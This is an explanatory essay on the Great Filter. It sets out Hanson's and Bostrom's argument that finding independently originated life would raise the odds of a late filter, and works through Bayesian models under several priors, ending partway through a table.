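# What finding extraterrestrial life would imply about the Great Filter

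## The Great Filter and why finding life would count as bad news

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that a lifeless planet ends up producing a civilisation visible across astronomical distances. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term in the 1990s. He started from the fact that astronomers have seen no large civilisation around any of the enormous number of stars in the observable universe. Something must therefore keep nearly every planet from getting from dead matter to such a civilisation.

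Hanson, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concluded that it would be bad news to find life that had begun separately from life on Earth, even fossil bacteria. Most people would be delighted by such a find, but it would suggest that life starts easily. Whatever keeps the sky empty would then have to act at a later stage, and humanity has not yet passed all of those stages.

### The silence

The puzzle goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1950 asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" As reconstructed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), his argument was that our galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each would give it many civilisations. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) extends the count to the observable universe. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars and the observable universe has about 100 billion galaxies,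 which makes roughly 10^22 stars (a one followed by 22 zeros).

Despite that number, nobody has seen a large, visible civilisation anywhere. "Visible" here means that a civilisation has expanded or built on such a scale that distant astronomers would notice it, so humanity today does not qualify. This definition matters for a common objection, that the search has barely begun and an empty sky is not yet a puzzle. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) report in *The Great Filter*, a summary of a discussion at an astronomy symposium, that some participants raised this objection, and they reply that astronomers would already have noticed a civilisation spreading through the galaxy. The objection is strong against inferences from failed radio searches but much weaker against inferences from the absence of visible civilisations.

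*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) argues from evolution and economics that we should expect some civilisations to spread through space. Life on Earth has moved into every niche it could reach, and it takes only a few individuals to try a new one. Most members of a civilisation may prefer to stay at home, but the few who leave will have the most descendants and resources. Bostrom adds that even one expansionist civilisation would have had time to reach us. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Self-copying probes that travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping to mine material and build more probes, could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they might need twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a species there could have failed a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds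 of millions of years ago.

Hanson also expects the expansion to be visible. Solar collectors made from a star's asteroids would change the star's light, and more ambitious colonists might take whole stars apart. But Jupiter and the Sun are intact, and astronomers can explain nearby stars and other galaxies well without invoking life.

### Nine stages from a star to a colonisation explosion

Hanson sets out a best-guess path:

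1. the right star system, including organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life, of the bacterial kind
4. complex single-celled life, such as cells with a nucleus
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where humanity is now
9. a colonisation explosion, in which a civilisation spreads outwards and fills the space it reaches

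He does not claim the list is complete. Radically different routes to expanding life would not ease the puzzle, because each would be another way for life to fill the universe.

At least one of the nine stages must be very improbable. If each had a one-in-ten chance, given the stage before, one star in a billion would get through all nine, and 10^22 stars would yield ten trillion visible civilisations. At one in a hundred per stage, there would still be ten thousand. For the expected number to be one, the geometric mean of the nine chances must be about 1 in 280, so at least one stage must be that hard or harder. If most of the others are easy, the hard one must be astronomically hard.

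This clashes with what specialists in each field tend to believe. Many biologists have offered plausible accounts in which no single evolutionary stage seems especially improbable. Technological optimists have an equally plausible account of the last stage, under which Hanson thinks our descendants have a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an expansion within a million years. If all these accounts were right, the sky should be full of advanced civilizations. At least one of them is wrong, and which one it is matters a good deal for humanity.

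The improbability may be spread over several steps. In a more detailed version, Hanson counts roughly nine hard biological steps, which differ slightly from the nine stages above, and adds two more: getting a suitable star and planet, and not destroying ourselves or permanently banning colonisation. If each of the eleven has a one in a hundred chance, the chance of passing them all is 10^-22, as Wilman and colleagues spell out. That is just small enough that we would expect about one success among 10^22 stars. For a biological step, a one in a hundred chance means that it would normally take about 30 billion years but happened here in about 0.3 billion.

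The early filter is the part of the Great Filter before humanity's present stage, and the late filter is the part after it. Hanson guesses that most of the improbability lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, which would put it in the early filter, but he says there is "ample room for disagreement".

### The same idea in four letters

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, compress the stages into four quantities:

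- N is the number of potentially habitable planets in the observable universe, perhaps around 10^22.
- r is the chance that one of them develops simple life.
- s is the chance that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours.
- q is the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible.

Hanson's first stage goes into N, his second and third into r, the fourth to the eighth into s, and the ninth into q. (Verendel and Häggström put the boundary between r and s at amoebas, which are already complex cells. For a Martian microbe, Hanson's third stage is the more useful boundary.)

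Multiply all four and the result is the number of visible civilisations one should expect. Astronomers see none, which suggests that

N × r × s × q is at most about 1.

The expected number is put at "about 1" because a value well above 1 would make the silence very unlikely. If each planet succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − rsq)^N, which is very nearly e^(−Nrsq). The chance of complete silence is therefore about 5 per cent if the expected number, Nrsq, is 3, and about 1 in 22,000 if it is 10. Verendel and Häggström call the relation a plausible conjecture, given the silence, and not a known truth.

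With N at 10^22, the product of r, s and q can be no more than about 10^-22, but we can't infer from the silence how small each one is. It might be that r is 10^-20, s is one in a hundred, and nearly every civilisation like ours goes on to become visible. Or r and s could both be one in ten and q 10^-20, so that almost none do. Astronomers would see the same dark sky in both cases, but the people living at stage eight would face very different futures.

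### How a find would move the odds

Evidence about r can help to tell these cases apart, and Bayes' rule describes how. Suppose that parcels sent to your street almost never arrive. Either the depot loses 99 in every 100 and the van delivers whatever it gets, or the depot passes everything on and the van loses 99 in every 100. You have no reason to favour one explanation, so your prior, the degree of belief you hold before the evidence, is even odds. Now you look up one parcel, picked at random from all those sent, and learn that it left the depot safely. If the van is to blame, this was certain to happen. If the depot is to blame, it had a chance of 1 in 100. The ratio of those two probabilities, here 100, is the Bayes factor, and the rule is

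posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The posterior, your degree of belief after the evidence, is 100 to 1 that the van loses the parcels, or about 99 per cent. The evidence is good news about the depot, but because you already knew that hardly anything arrives, it is also evidence against the van. If your own parcel is on the van now, you have reason to worry.

Humanity's position in the argument resembles that of the parcel on the van. The reasoning goes like this:

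1. The Great Filter as a whole is large. With N around 10^22 and no visible civilisation, r × s × q can hardly exceed 10^-22.
2. Life with an independent origin on a neighbouring planet would be strong evidence that an early step is easy, in other words that r is not tiny.
3. The silence is as complete as before, so the improbability that no longer fits into r must go into the steps that remain, s and q.
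4. Nobody knows how it divides between s, which lies behind us, and q, which lies ahead. Some belief should therefore shift towards a small q.

The find would thus raise the probability of a substantial late filter.

Finding life on a single neighbouring world would be strong evidence against a tiny r, because a tiny r would make such a find very unlikely. If r were 10^-20, the chance that Mars also produced life would be 10^-20. Bostrom argues that two independent origins in one planetary system would mean that life must have started millions of times across the galaxy. How much this should change our expectations for q has to be calculated, and the answer depends on the beliefs one starts from.

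The step from "s × q is tiny" to "q is probably smaller than we thought" leaves the most room for judgement. Someone already convinced that complex cells are a once-in-a-universe accident could hear of Martian bacteria and hardly change their view of the future, because a tiny s would already explain why s × q is tiny. Bostrom accepts this. He writes that we could still hope the filter lay in our past if we found very simple life, but that there would be less room for that hope the more complex the life was.

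### The Martian meteorite

The argument had a possible test case from the beginning. Hanson wrote a first version of his essay in 1996 and finished the standard one in September 1998. In August 1996, a group led by the NASA scientist David McKay reported possible traces of ancient life in ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica in 1984. The group described small globules of carbonate containing grains of magnetite and iron sulphide like those that some bacteria make. They also found organic molecules in the same areas, and egg-shaped and elongated forms, mostly 20 to 100 nanometres long, that resembled fossil microbes. They granted that none of these observations was conclusive alone and based their case on finding them close together.

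In *Remarks on the Possible Discovery of Life on Mars*, US President Clinton (1996) asked for further review and said that the discovery, if confirmed, would be "one of the most stunning insights into our universe" that science had produced. Hanson saw the same report as a threat to optimism. If Mars once had single-celled life different enough from ours to imply a separate origin, then the whole path from dead matter to simple cells must be fairly easy, unless the two young planets shared some unusual environment. Anyone hopeful about humanity's future would then need to find the improbability in some other past step.

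Hanson's condition that life began separately on Mars and Earth matters because, he wrote, we would learn little if it had begun on one planet and a rock had carried it to the other. We can't rule out such a transfer, since ALH84001 is itself a piece of Mars that reached Earth.

The claim about the meteorite did not hold up well. *Meteorite-Based Debate Over Martian Life Is Far from Over* describes an informal 1997 poll of more than 100 scientists, who typically gave about even odds that Mars once had life but only a one-in-five chance that McKay's group had found the proof. Five years after the announcement, researchers had dismissed three of the four original lines of evidence, according to Scientific American's *Crystal Study Counters Case for Former Life on Mars*. In January 2022, a team under Andrew Steele of the Carnegie Institution for Science traced the meteorite's organic material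 to reactions between water and rock (NASA, *An Update from ALH84001*, 2022). Gizmodo reported at the time that the scientists behind the original claim were not persuaded. Most of their colleagues had stopped believing it long before.

Other Martian candidates have followed. The Space Review's *The greatest story on planet Mars* compares the events of 1996 with a NASA press conference on 10 September 2025 about new evidence consistent with past life there. None of the candidates has won general acceptance, so the bad news that Hanson described remains hypothetical for now. Nadia Drake (2026), in *Has NASA already found life on Mars?*, recounts a long series of supposed discoveries that did not hold up under better instruments, along with the inconclusive soil tests of the Viking landers in 1976. She also quotes an astrobiologist who finds it increasingly hard to explain everything on Mars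 without life but is not ready to announce a discovery.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom took up the argument in *MIT Technology Review* in 2008, after the discovery of water on Mars had raised hopes of life there. He credited Hanson with the term "Great Filter" and said he hoped the probes would find nothing, writing that "dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit."

Bostrom also argues that a late filter would have to stop practically every civilisation to account for the silence. A collapse that sets a civilisation back a few thousand years would not be enough, because that delay is negligible on a cosmic timescale. Asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes are also poor candidates. They might destroy many civilisations, but some would escape, and even a few survivors could spread far enough for us to notice them. He thinks the most likely late filter is a technology that nearly every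 advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster.

### "But life arose here"

Many readers feel that the argument gives an early filter too much credit. They reason that since life arose on Earth, the one planet anyone has examined closely, it surely arises on plenty of others. In *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (Centauri Dreams, 2008), a review of Bostrom's article, Paul Gilster remarked that the hopeful scenario of an early filter seems to put Earth back at the centre of the universe, as a bizarre exception to the rule.

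Bostrom replies that this overlooks an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when we can receive the evidence only if things turned out one way. Suppose intelligent life evolves either on a good share of suitable planets or on only one in a million billion. Under both hypotheses, all observers will find that intelligent life evolved on their own planet, because there are no observers on planets where it didn't evolve. As long as the universe is big enough to contain a few planets where it did, we should expect our own existence equally under either hypothesis. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the odds between the hypotheses stay the same.

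Suppose the tracking website lists only parcels that have already left the depot. You then learn nothing about how many parcels the depot loses by looking one up. Earth is like a parcel on that list, but Mars is not, or at least not in the same way, because we could have existed and found Mars sterile. Finding life there would therefore be real evidence about r. Verendel and Häggström follow Bostrom in leaving our own existence out of their calculation, but they add that "the jury is still out". Whether to leave it out seems to depend on whether one accepts the self-sampling assumption or the self-indication assumption, two competing rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers.

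A subtler form of the objection appeals to how early life arose on Earth. Wilman and colleagues put its appearance at more than 3.8 billion years ago, quite soon after conditions allowed it, and suggest that this could make the origin of life an unlikely place for the filter. A result in Hanson's essay weakens that inference. In the essay's example, someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The attempt will almost certainly fail. In the rare cases where all five locks open in time, the two easy ones take about their usual time, averaging 0.0096 and 0.075 hours. The third averages 0.20 hours, and the last two average 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other.

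If a step succeeds at a constant rate f, the chance that it takes less than time t is 1 − e^(−ft), or about ft when ft is small. For a series of hard steps, the probability density of any particular set of durations is then roughly the product of the rates, however the available time is divided among the steps. Among the cases where every step succeeds in time, the distribution of durations therefore doesn't depend on the rates, so each hard step takes a similar share of the time, whether it was difficult or close to impossible.

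By this result, life's early start on Earth is only weak evidence that life starts easily. Hanson can date the origin of life only to somewhere in the first half-billion years or so after the planet cooled, and he estimates that a typical hard step here took about 0.3 billion years, so even an extremely improbable origin would fit that window. The result also limits what we can learn from one of Bostrom's tests for a good filter candidate, which is whether the step took a long time after its prerequisites were in place. He notes, for example, that cells with a nucleus took some 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler ones. A long delay helps to separate hard steps from easy ones, but we can't use it to tell whether a hard step's odds were one in a thousand or one in 10^20, which is the difference that matters for the Great Filter.

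### Filters behind and ahead

Bostrom concedes that the filter need not have a single location, behind us or ahead, though both writers often speak as if it does. Intelligent life might be extremely unlikely to arise on any given planet, and also very unlikely to colonise space once it exists. Wilman and colleagues likewise allow for an early and a late filter of comparable difficulty.

This makes good news weaker than bad news in one respect. If r × s is 10^-22 or less, then N × r × s × q ≤ 1 holds for every possible value of q, so the silence puts no limit on our chances in either direction. They could be excellent or one in a thousand. Bostrom writes that a barren Mars would give "some grounds for hope", but that being alone in the universe would not mean our survival is safe.

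An ordinary catastrophe would explain little of the Great Filter, even if it were grave enough to deserve a great deal of effort to prevent. Hanson considers the possibility that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological ruin. Those odds would be terrible for the people concerned, but they would account for only six of the filter's 22 powers of ten, and most of the filter would still need some other explanation.

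### What the argument takes for granted

Several assumptions carry the inference from a fossil microbe to a darker future, and each needs testing:

- The silence is real and needs a large filter to explain it. Civilisations might be common but hard to see, or travel between the stars might be far harder than it looks. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* goes further and contends that, once we take scientific uncertainty properly into account, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. On that view the silence gives no reason for pessimism about human survival.
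- The find is truly life, and it had an independent origin.
- An easy start tells us nothing about how easy the later steps are. If some universes favour complexity at every level, a high r might go with a high s and a high q. More generally, Verendel and Häggström found that the direction of the update depends critically on the prior.
- Our own existence carries no information about r and s.
- q is a fair guide to what will happen to us. A civilisation can fail to become visible because it dies young, but also because it lives for a very long time and never spreads.

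## How much one discovery of simple life should change the odds

Verendel and Häggström tested the argument by putting it into a probability model, in a paper they posted in 2015 and later published in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. Their results with the first two priors support Hanson and Bostrom. A single find of simple life lowers the expected value of q, the chance that a civilisation like ours becomes visible. The expected value roughly halves with one prior and falls by less than a fifth with the other.

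### What goes into the model

The model holds N fixed and treats r, s and q as unknown. Two pieces of data then reshape the prior for them.

The silence counts as N separate failures, with a combined probability of very nearly e^(−Nrsq). The find is hypothetical and counts as one success with chance r: someone examines a planet, and it has life. (For an extinct microbe the chance would be r(1 − s), because the planet never went on to produce a civilisation, but when s is small that is practically r.)

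Verendel and Häggström then follow the expected value of q, which is the average of q over all the possibilities, weighted by how believable each one is. If E stands for an average over the prior, then

expected q after the silence = E[q × e^(−Nrsq)] / E[e^(−Nrsq)]

expected q after the silence and the find = E[q × r × e^(−Nrsq)] / E[r × e^(−Nrsq)].

The only difference is the extra r, which gives more weight to universes where life starts easily. The paper shows its results as graphs, so the figures below come from a new calculation using the same model with N = 10^22.

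### A prior with every value equally likely

Under the simplest prior, r, s and q are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expected value of q is 0.5 before any data. It falls to about 0.038 given the silence, and to about 0.020 given one discovery of simple life as well.

Given only the silence, q, r and s all have the same expected value, 0.038, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The discovery raises the expected value of r to about 0.5. Lower values of s and q must then account for the silence, and the expected value of each falls to 0.020.

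Once r is known to be sizeable, the silence requires s × q to be no more than roughly 10^-22. For any given q, s must then lie below about 10^-22/q, and under a uniform prior the probability of that is proportional to 1/q. The posterior density of q is therefore also proportional to 1/q, which gives every power of ten between 10^-22 and 1 the same weight. The average of this distribution is 1/ln N, and since ln N is 50.7, this gives the 0.020. Before the find, the average is close to 2/ln N, so the find halves it.

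The calculation depends only on the logarithm of N, so the exact number of planets hardly matters. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, uses an estimate of about 5 × 10^20 terrestrial planets, roughly a twentieth as many, which would lower expected q from 0.041 to 0.021.

### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

A uniform prior, which gives every value of r the same probability, is a strong assumption in this problem, even though it seems fair when we know nothing. It gives a 90 per cent chance that r is above one in ten and only a one in a million chance that it is below one in a million.

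Verendel and Häggström themselves object to the prior on these grounds. Perhaps life can't begin until a particular long RNA molecule comes together by chance, after which evolution takes over. That could easily make r smaller than 10^-50. Nobody knows enough chemistry to dismiss the idea, yet the uniform prior gives an r that small a probability of only 10^-50. In the blog post *The New York Times claim about extraterrestrials was pulled out of thin air*, Häggström (2016) makes the same point about r × s, the chance that a planet produces a civilisation like ours. He says that none of the values 0.9, 10^-10 and 10^-100 is implausible.

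In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) estimated how often life starts on a young planet. With a uniform prior, the data made almost no difference to their estimate. Before they considered any evidence, that prior made a rate below one origin per trillion years a hundred times less likely than a rate below one per ten billion years. They argue that an earlier estimate by other researchers found life to be common almost entirely because it implicitly used a uniform prior.

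A uniform prior also depends on the choice of variable. Lacki points out that a prior that is uniform in a variable is not uniform in its logarithm. Two people who both claim to know nothing about r disagree by dozens of powers of ten if one treats all values of r as equally likely and the other treats all values of log r as equally likely.

Häggström's *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* shows, without using infinities or logarithms, that treating all possibilities alike can produce an extreme belief that is hard to change with evidence. In its example, an image is a million pixels wide and a million high, each pixel is black or white, and every possible image has the same probability. Under this prior, the image will almost certainly look evenly grey. Even after seeing that three quarters of it are solid black, a person with this prior would still be sure that the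 last quarter is grey.

Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, prefers to call such priors "diffuse" instead of "uninformative", for a similar reason. He calculates how many planets a perfect survey that finds no sign of life must cover to give strong evidence that none of them has the sign. The answer is 9 with a uniform prior and 32 with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for expressing ignorance. A planned space telescope might examine about 25 planets, so whether an empty result counted as strong evidence would depend on which of these priors an astronomer used.

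The silence is a further argument against the uniform prior. Under that prior, the probability that 10^22 planets produce no visible civilisation is about 1.3 × 10^-19, or less than one in a billion billion. A prior that gave substantial weight to tiny values would make the silence unsurprising. If the silence is real, this seems to be a good reason to give very little credit to the uniform prior and the halving it produces.

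### A prior with every power of ten equally likely

Verendel and Häggström's second prior is log-uniform. It gives r the same probability of lying between 0.1 and 1 as between 0.01 and 0.1, or between 10^-57 and 10^-56, and treats s and q the same way. Without a lower limit, the probabilities would add up to infinity, so they set one, "somewhat arbitrarily", at 10^-100.

With this prior, expected q is about 0.0042 after the silence and 0.0035 after the find. Readers can work this out almost by hand.

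Write r as 10^-a, s as 10^-b and q as 10^-c. The log-uniform prior means that a, b and c can each fall anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability. We can picture the possibilities as a cube with sides of length 100, in which every point is one way the universe might be. The product r × s × q is 10^-(a+b+c). With 10^22 planets, the silence therefore requires

a + b + c ≥ 22, approximately.

The powers of ten can come from any of the three steps, as long as they sum to at least 22.

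The silence of the sky rules out one corner of the cube, where all three exponents are small. That corner has a volume of 22³/6, or about 1,775, out of 1,000,000. About 99.8 per cent of the possibilities remain, so someone with this prior would have expected an empty sky.

Before the find, the expected value of q is the average of 10^-c over what is left of the cube. The integral of 10^-c over the whole cube is 10,000/ln 10, or 4,343, and the missing corner accounts for 101 of that. The average is therefore (4,343 − 101)/998,225, or 0.00425, only slightly below the 0.00434 it would have been without the silence.

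**Expected q after the find.** Finding life multiplies the weight of each point by r, which is 10^-a. That wipes out nearly everything except the face of the cube where a is close to 0. To keep things simple, set a to exactly 0. We are left with a square in which b and c each run from 0 to 100, and they must now supply the 22 powers of ten between them. This removes a triangle with an area of 22²/2, or 242, from a square of 10,000. Over the full square 10^-c adds up to 43.43, of which the triangle accounts for 9.37. The new average is

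(43.43 − 9.37)/(10,000 − 242) = 0.0035.

The full calculation also gives 0.0035, without rounding a to 0 or using a sharp cutoff at 22. Expected q has fallen by about 18 per cent.

The drop is modest because the prior for s allows such small values. Almost all of the average comes from the region where c is near 0, meaning that civilisations like ours have a decent chance of becoming visible. After the find, the only part of that region left is where s alone accounts for all 22 powers of ten. But 78 per cent of the prior for s already lies below 10^-22, so most of the hopeful possibilities remain.

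### Why the step from microbes to us matters so much

Compare two hypotheses about the future: q is close to 1, or q is so small that it could explain the whole silence by itself. If q is tiny, the silence is no surprise whatever r and s are. If q is close to 1, then r × s must be tiny, and after a find of simple life s must be tiny on its own. The find therefore multiplies the odds on the hopeful hypothesis by

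(probability that s alone is below 10^-22) / (probability that r × s is below 10^-22),

where both probabilities come from the prior.

Two imaginary biologists, Ana and Ben, illustrate how much reasonable people can differ on this. For simplicity, suppose r, s and q are each either sizeable or tiny, where tiny means small enough to explain the silence alone. Both biologists give a 50 per cent chance that r is tiny, and the same for q. Ana thinks that complex cells or intelligence required extraordinary luck, and gives a 90 per cent chance that s is tiny. Ben thinks that evolution eventually produces both, and gives a 10 per cent chance.

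After taking the silence into account, Ana gives a 49 per cent chance that q is sizeable, and Ben gives 35 per cent. Then a probe brings back a Martian microbe that originated independently of life on Earth. Ana's figure falls to 47 per cent and Ben's to 9 per cent. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, but Ben's figure falls further because he, unlike Ana, had explained the silence by assuming that life rarely begins.

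The more confident someone already is that evolving from microbes to humans required an extremely improbable step, the less finding a microbe should raise their estimate that the Great Filter lies ahead. How bad the news is may therefore depend more on their view of evolutionary biology than on anything about Mars.

There is a serious case for allowing s a wide range of values. A companion piece to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that our uncertainty about the step from simple life to intelligence could span a hundred powers of ten, much like our uncertainty about the origin of life. All life on Earth uses almost exactly the same genetic code and machinery, which have changed only slightly in some 10^40 cell divisions. Many biologists think a different system came before. If that system was just as stable, the switch to ours might have been extremely rare, and a planet where it never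 happened might have only microbes until its star died. The universe could then have abundant life but almost no intelligence. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) likewise treats each step after the origin of life as a point where progress may stall.

Nobody can rule out a tiny s, though none of this shows that s is tiny. That possibility is enough to reduce how much a discovery should change the odds. Ben might fairly reply that nobody has to give a possibility a probability of 78 per cent just because it can't be ruled out.

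### Where should the powers of ten stop?

That 78 per cent comes from the lower limit. The range for s spans 100 powers of ten, and 78 of them lie below 10^-22. If the limit were 10^-30, only 8 out of 30 would, or 27 per cent, and expected q would fall from about 0.011 to about 0.006. Here is the same calculation for several limits, applied equally to r, s and q.

| Smallest value allowed | Prior chance that s alone is below 10^-22 | Expected q after the silence | Expected q after the silence and one find | Fall |
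|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-25 | 12% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 67% |
| 10^-30 | 27% | 0.011 | 0.006 | 50% |
| 10^-50 | 56% | 0.0080 | 0.0055 | 31% |
| 10^-100 | 78% | 0.0042 | 0.0035 | 18% |
| 10^-200 | 89% | 0.0022 | 0.0020 | 10% |
| 10^-1000 | 98% | 0.000434 | 0.000425 | 2% |

The find is bad news in every row, but how bad ranges from trivial to dreadful. If the lower limit on s and q were much higher, at 10^-10 each, their product could be no smaller than 10^-20. Common microbes would then be almost impossible to reconcile with a silent sky, and it would be sensible to doubt the silence, the find or the prior.

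There is no obvious natural lower limit for the rate at which life starts. Spiegel and Turner tried three, corresponding roughly to one origin in the observable universe, one in our galaxy and one per 200 stars. Their median estimate was fairly steady, but the lowest rate they could exclude with confidence kept falling as they lowered the limit. They also calculated that finding life with an independent origin on Mars would make very low rates far less believable. Such a find would do much to settle the argument about the lower limit for r, but not about the limits for s and q, which determine how worried we should be.

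Life's early start on Earth can't set a lower limit on r either, as Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) agree in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. A prior for r therefore has to give very small values some probability.

The physicist Max Tegmark argued from a log-uniform prior that we are probably alone. If the chance of intelligent life on a planet could lie anywhere down to 10^-100 or far lower, little of the prior is left for values high enough to give us neighbours. Tegmark left the lower limit open, but Lacki notes that physics allows the observable universe only a finite number of configurations, which suggests a natural limit with about 10^122 zeros after the decimal point. Someone with that prior would start with odds of around one in 10^122 that aliens exist in the observable universe. No evidence could persuade them, because fraud or hallucination would always be a likelier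 explanation. Even if scientists reported finding an alien microbe, they would sooner believe that every scientist involved had made a mistake than that r was large.

Lacki's solution is to spread belief more evenly over the number of conditions that have to be met. If intelligent life needs n independent conditions, each with a chance of one half, its probability is 2^-n. We may not know whether n is closer to 10, 100 or 1,000, so Lacki gives each of these scales the same weight. This "log log" prior can extend to extremely small probabilities and still respond to evidence. If we applied it to s with the old limit of 10^-100, the chance that s alone is below 10^-22 would be a little over a quarter, not 78 per cent. That is close to what the log-uniform prior gives when it stops at 10^-30, so changing the prior's shape, like raising its lower limit, would make a microbe count for much more.

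The lower limits on r, s and q can also differ. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and its companion piece treat the origin of life as uncertain by a hundred powers of ten or more, but the lifetime of a civilisation by only about seven or eight. Lifetime is not the same thing as q, but suppose that q could be no smaller than 10^-7, while r and s could go down to 10^-100. Expected q would then start much higher, and a discovery would lower it only from 0.062 to 0.060.

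*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* reports a similar pattern for the silence. Depending on how the silence was modelled, it lowered the paper's median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37. The median lifetime of civilisations fell by a factor of about two at most. Evidence that a product is small mostly lowers the factor we were least sure about. The paper adds that its conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven powers of ten. One discovery of simple life would remove much of the uncertainty about r but none of the uncertainty about s.

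### Other ways to summarise q

Expected q is worth attention because it is the probability we should give to a typical civilisation at our stage becoming visible, after averaging over our uncertainty. Someone who took q as a guide to humanity's chances would want this number when betting on whether we will become visible.

Under the log-uniform prior, an expected q of 0.0042 reflects a small chance that q is fairly large and a big chance that it is practically zero, not that q is probably near 0.4 per cent. This pessimism comes from the prior, which spreads q over a hundred powers of ten and gave an expected q of 0.0043 before any observations. Only the change from 0.0043 to 0.0042 reflects evidence.

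An average can also be far from most of a distribution. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in our galaxy before accounting for the silence, but a median of 0.32. A few possibilities with very many civilisations raise the average, while more than half of the probability is below one civilisation per galaxy.

The same thing happens with q. The next table gives the expected value of q, its median and the probability that it is below one in a thousand, before and after simple life is discovered.

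| Prior | Expected q | Median q | Chance that q is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.038 → 0.020 | 3 × 10^-7 → 1 × 10^-11 | 75% → 86% |
| Log-uniform to 10^-30 | 0.011 → 0.006 | 10^-16.0 → 10^-18.8 | 92% → 96% |
| Log-uniform to 10^-100 | 0.0042 → 0.0035 | 10^-50.1 → 10^-51.2 | 97.1% → 97.6% |

With the uniform prior, the discovery halves the expected value and cuts the median by a factor of more than 20,000, so quoting only the median could make the news sound catastrophic. With the log-uniform prior down to 10^-100, the chance of a substantial late filter rises by half a percentage point, which sounds negligible. For thinking about humanity's future, the expected value and the last column seem more useful than the median, because it makes little practical difference whether q is 10^-7 or 10^-11. Either would mean that we almost certainly never become visible.

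### Independence does a lot of the work

Both priors treat r, s and q as independent, so before any data, learning one of them wouldn't help in guessing the others. The silence links them, because they can't all be large. In general, finding simple life lowers expected q exactly when r and q are negatively correlated after accounting for the silence, meaning that universes with a high r tend to have a low q. The change in expected q is the covariance of r and q divided by the expected value of r, both calculated after accounting for the silence.

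Independent priors usually produce that negative correlation, but not always. For an artificial exception, let r be either 10^-20 or 1, s either 10^-50 or 1, and q either 10^-3 or 1, all independent and with even odds on each value. Given the silence, the chance that q is 1 is about 41 per cent. Finding simple life then raises it to 50 per cent.

Before the find, a q of one in a thousand could help explain the empty sky. If r was 10^-20 and s was 1, there would be about a hundred civilisations like ours, and a modest late filter could plausibly stop them all. The find rules out that r. With life on practically every planet, a q of one in a thousand is not nearly enough to keep the sky empty, so s must be 10^-50. That value of s explains the silence by itself, which leaves q at its original even odds.

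The example depends on a few isolated values, and the smoother priors above don't give the same result. But it shows that logic alone doesn't make the discovery bad news, even when r, s and q are independent. Verendel and Häggström's third prior makes the three quantities dependent on one another, and under that prior, finding simple life raises expected q.

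## When easy beginnings would suggest an easy future

Verendel and Häggström link r, s and q because some possible universes may favour complexity at every level while others stay mostly sterile. They compare universes to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that keep changing according to a fixed rule. Some rules produce endlessly intricate patterns, while others soon leave the grid blank or repeating itself. If our universe is fertile, life, intelligence and visible civilisations should all arise fairly easily. Finding a microbe on Mars would suggest that it is fertile, and so give us reason for hope about our future.

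### One value for all three steps

Their third prior takes this idea to its limit by making r, s and q exactly equal. The shared value again has a log-uniform prior down to 10^-100. With 10^22 planets, the silence means the cube of this value can't be much more than 10^-22, so the value itself can't be much more than 5 × 10^-8.

Verendel and Häggström show the result as a graph. The same calculation with N = 10^22 gives an expected q of 1.9 × 10^-10 given the silence alone and 2.3 × 10^-8 after one find of simple life, so the find improves the outlook by a factor of about 120. Before the find, the shared value could lie anywhere between 10^-100 and 5 × 10^-8. The find shifts nearly all the probability to the top of that range.

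The prospects are still very poor, because a q of 2.3 × 10^-8 means that only about one in 40 million civilisations like ours becomes visible. Before anyone looked at the sky, the expected q was 0.0043. The silence lowers it by a factor of more than 20 million, since with this prior a tiny product means that all three chances are small. The find then raises it by a factor of only 120.

Verendel and Häggström find this prior "a bit too extreme" and grant that it dogmatically rules out every combination in which r, s and q differ. In their appendix, they replace it with a mixture that gives some weight, ε, to the uniform prior over all combinations and the rest to the prior with equal values, so that no region has zero probability. When ε is small enough, the equal-values part largely determines expected q both before and after the find, so the find still raises it. With 10^22 planets, expected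 q rises even when ε is 99.9 per cent, because the silence is so improbable under the uniform prior that this part of the mixture is left with almost no weight.

Mixing in the independent log-uniform prior is a harder test, because the silence doesn't count against it. Suppose someone gives even odds to that prior and to the equal-values one. A find then raises expected q from 0.0022 to 0.0035. After the silence, the chance that a given planet has life is about 1 in 5 billion if the three values are equal, and about 1 in 240 if they are independent. The find therefore favours independence by a factor of about 20 million, and expected q is higher under independence. The find is good news here because it is evidence against a link between the three values. It is bad news only for someone who was already more than about 80 per cent sure of independence.

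### Which links matter

Setting all three chances equal hides the opposite effects of different links. The table shows the results when only some are equal, again with log-uniform priors down to 10^-100 and 10^22 planets.

| Which chances are equal | Expected q after the silence | Expected q after the silence and one find |
|---|---|---|
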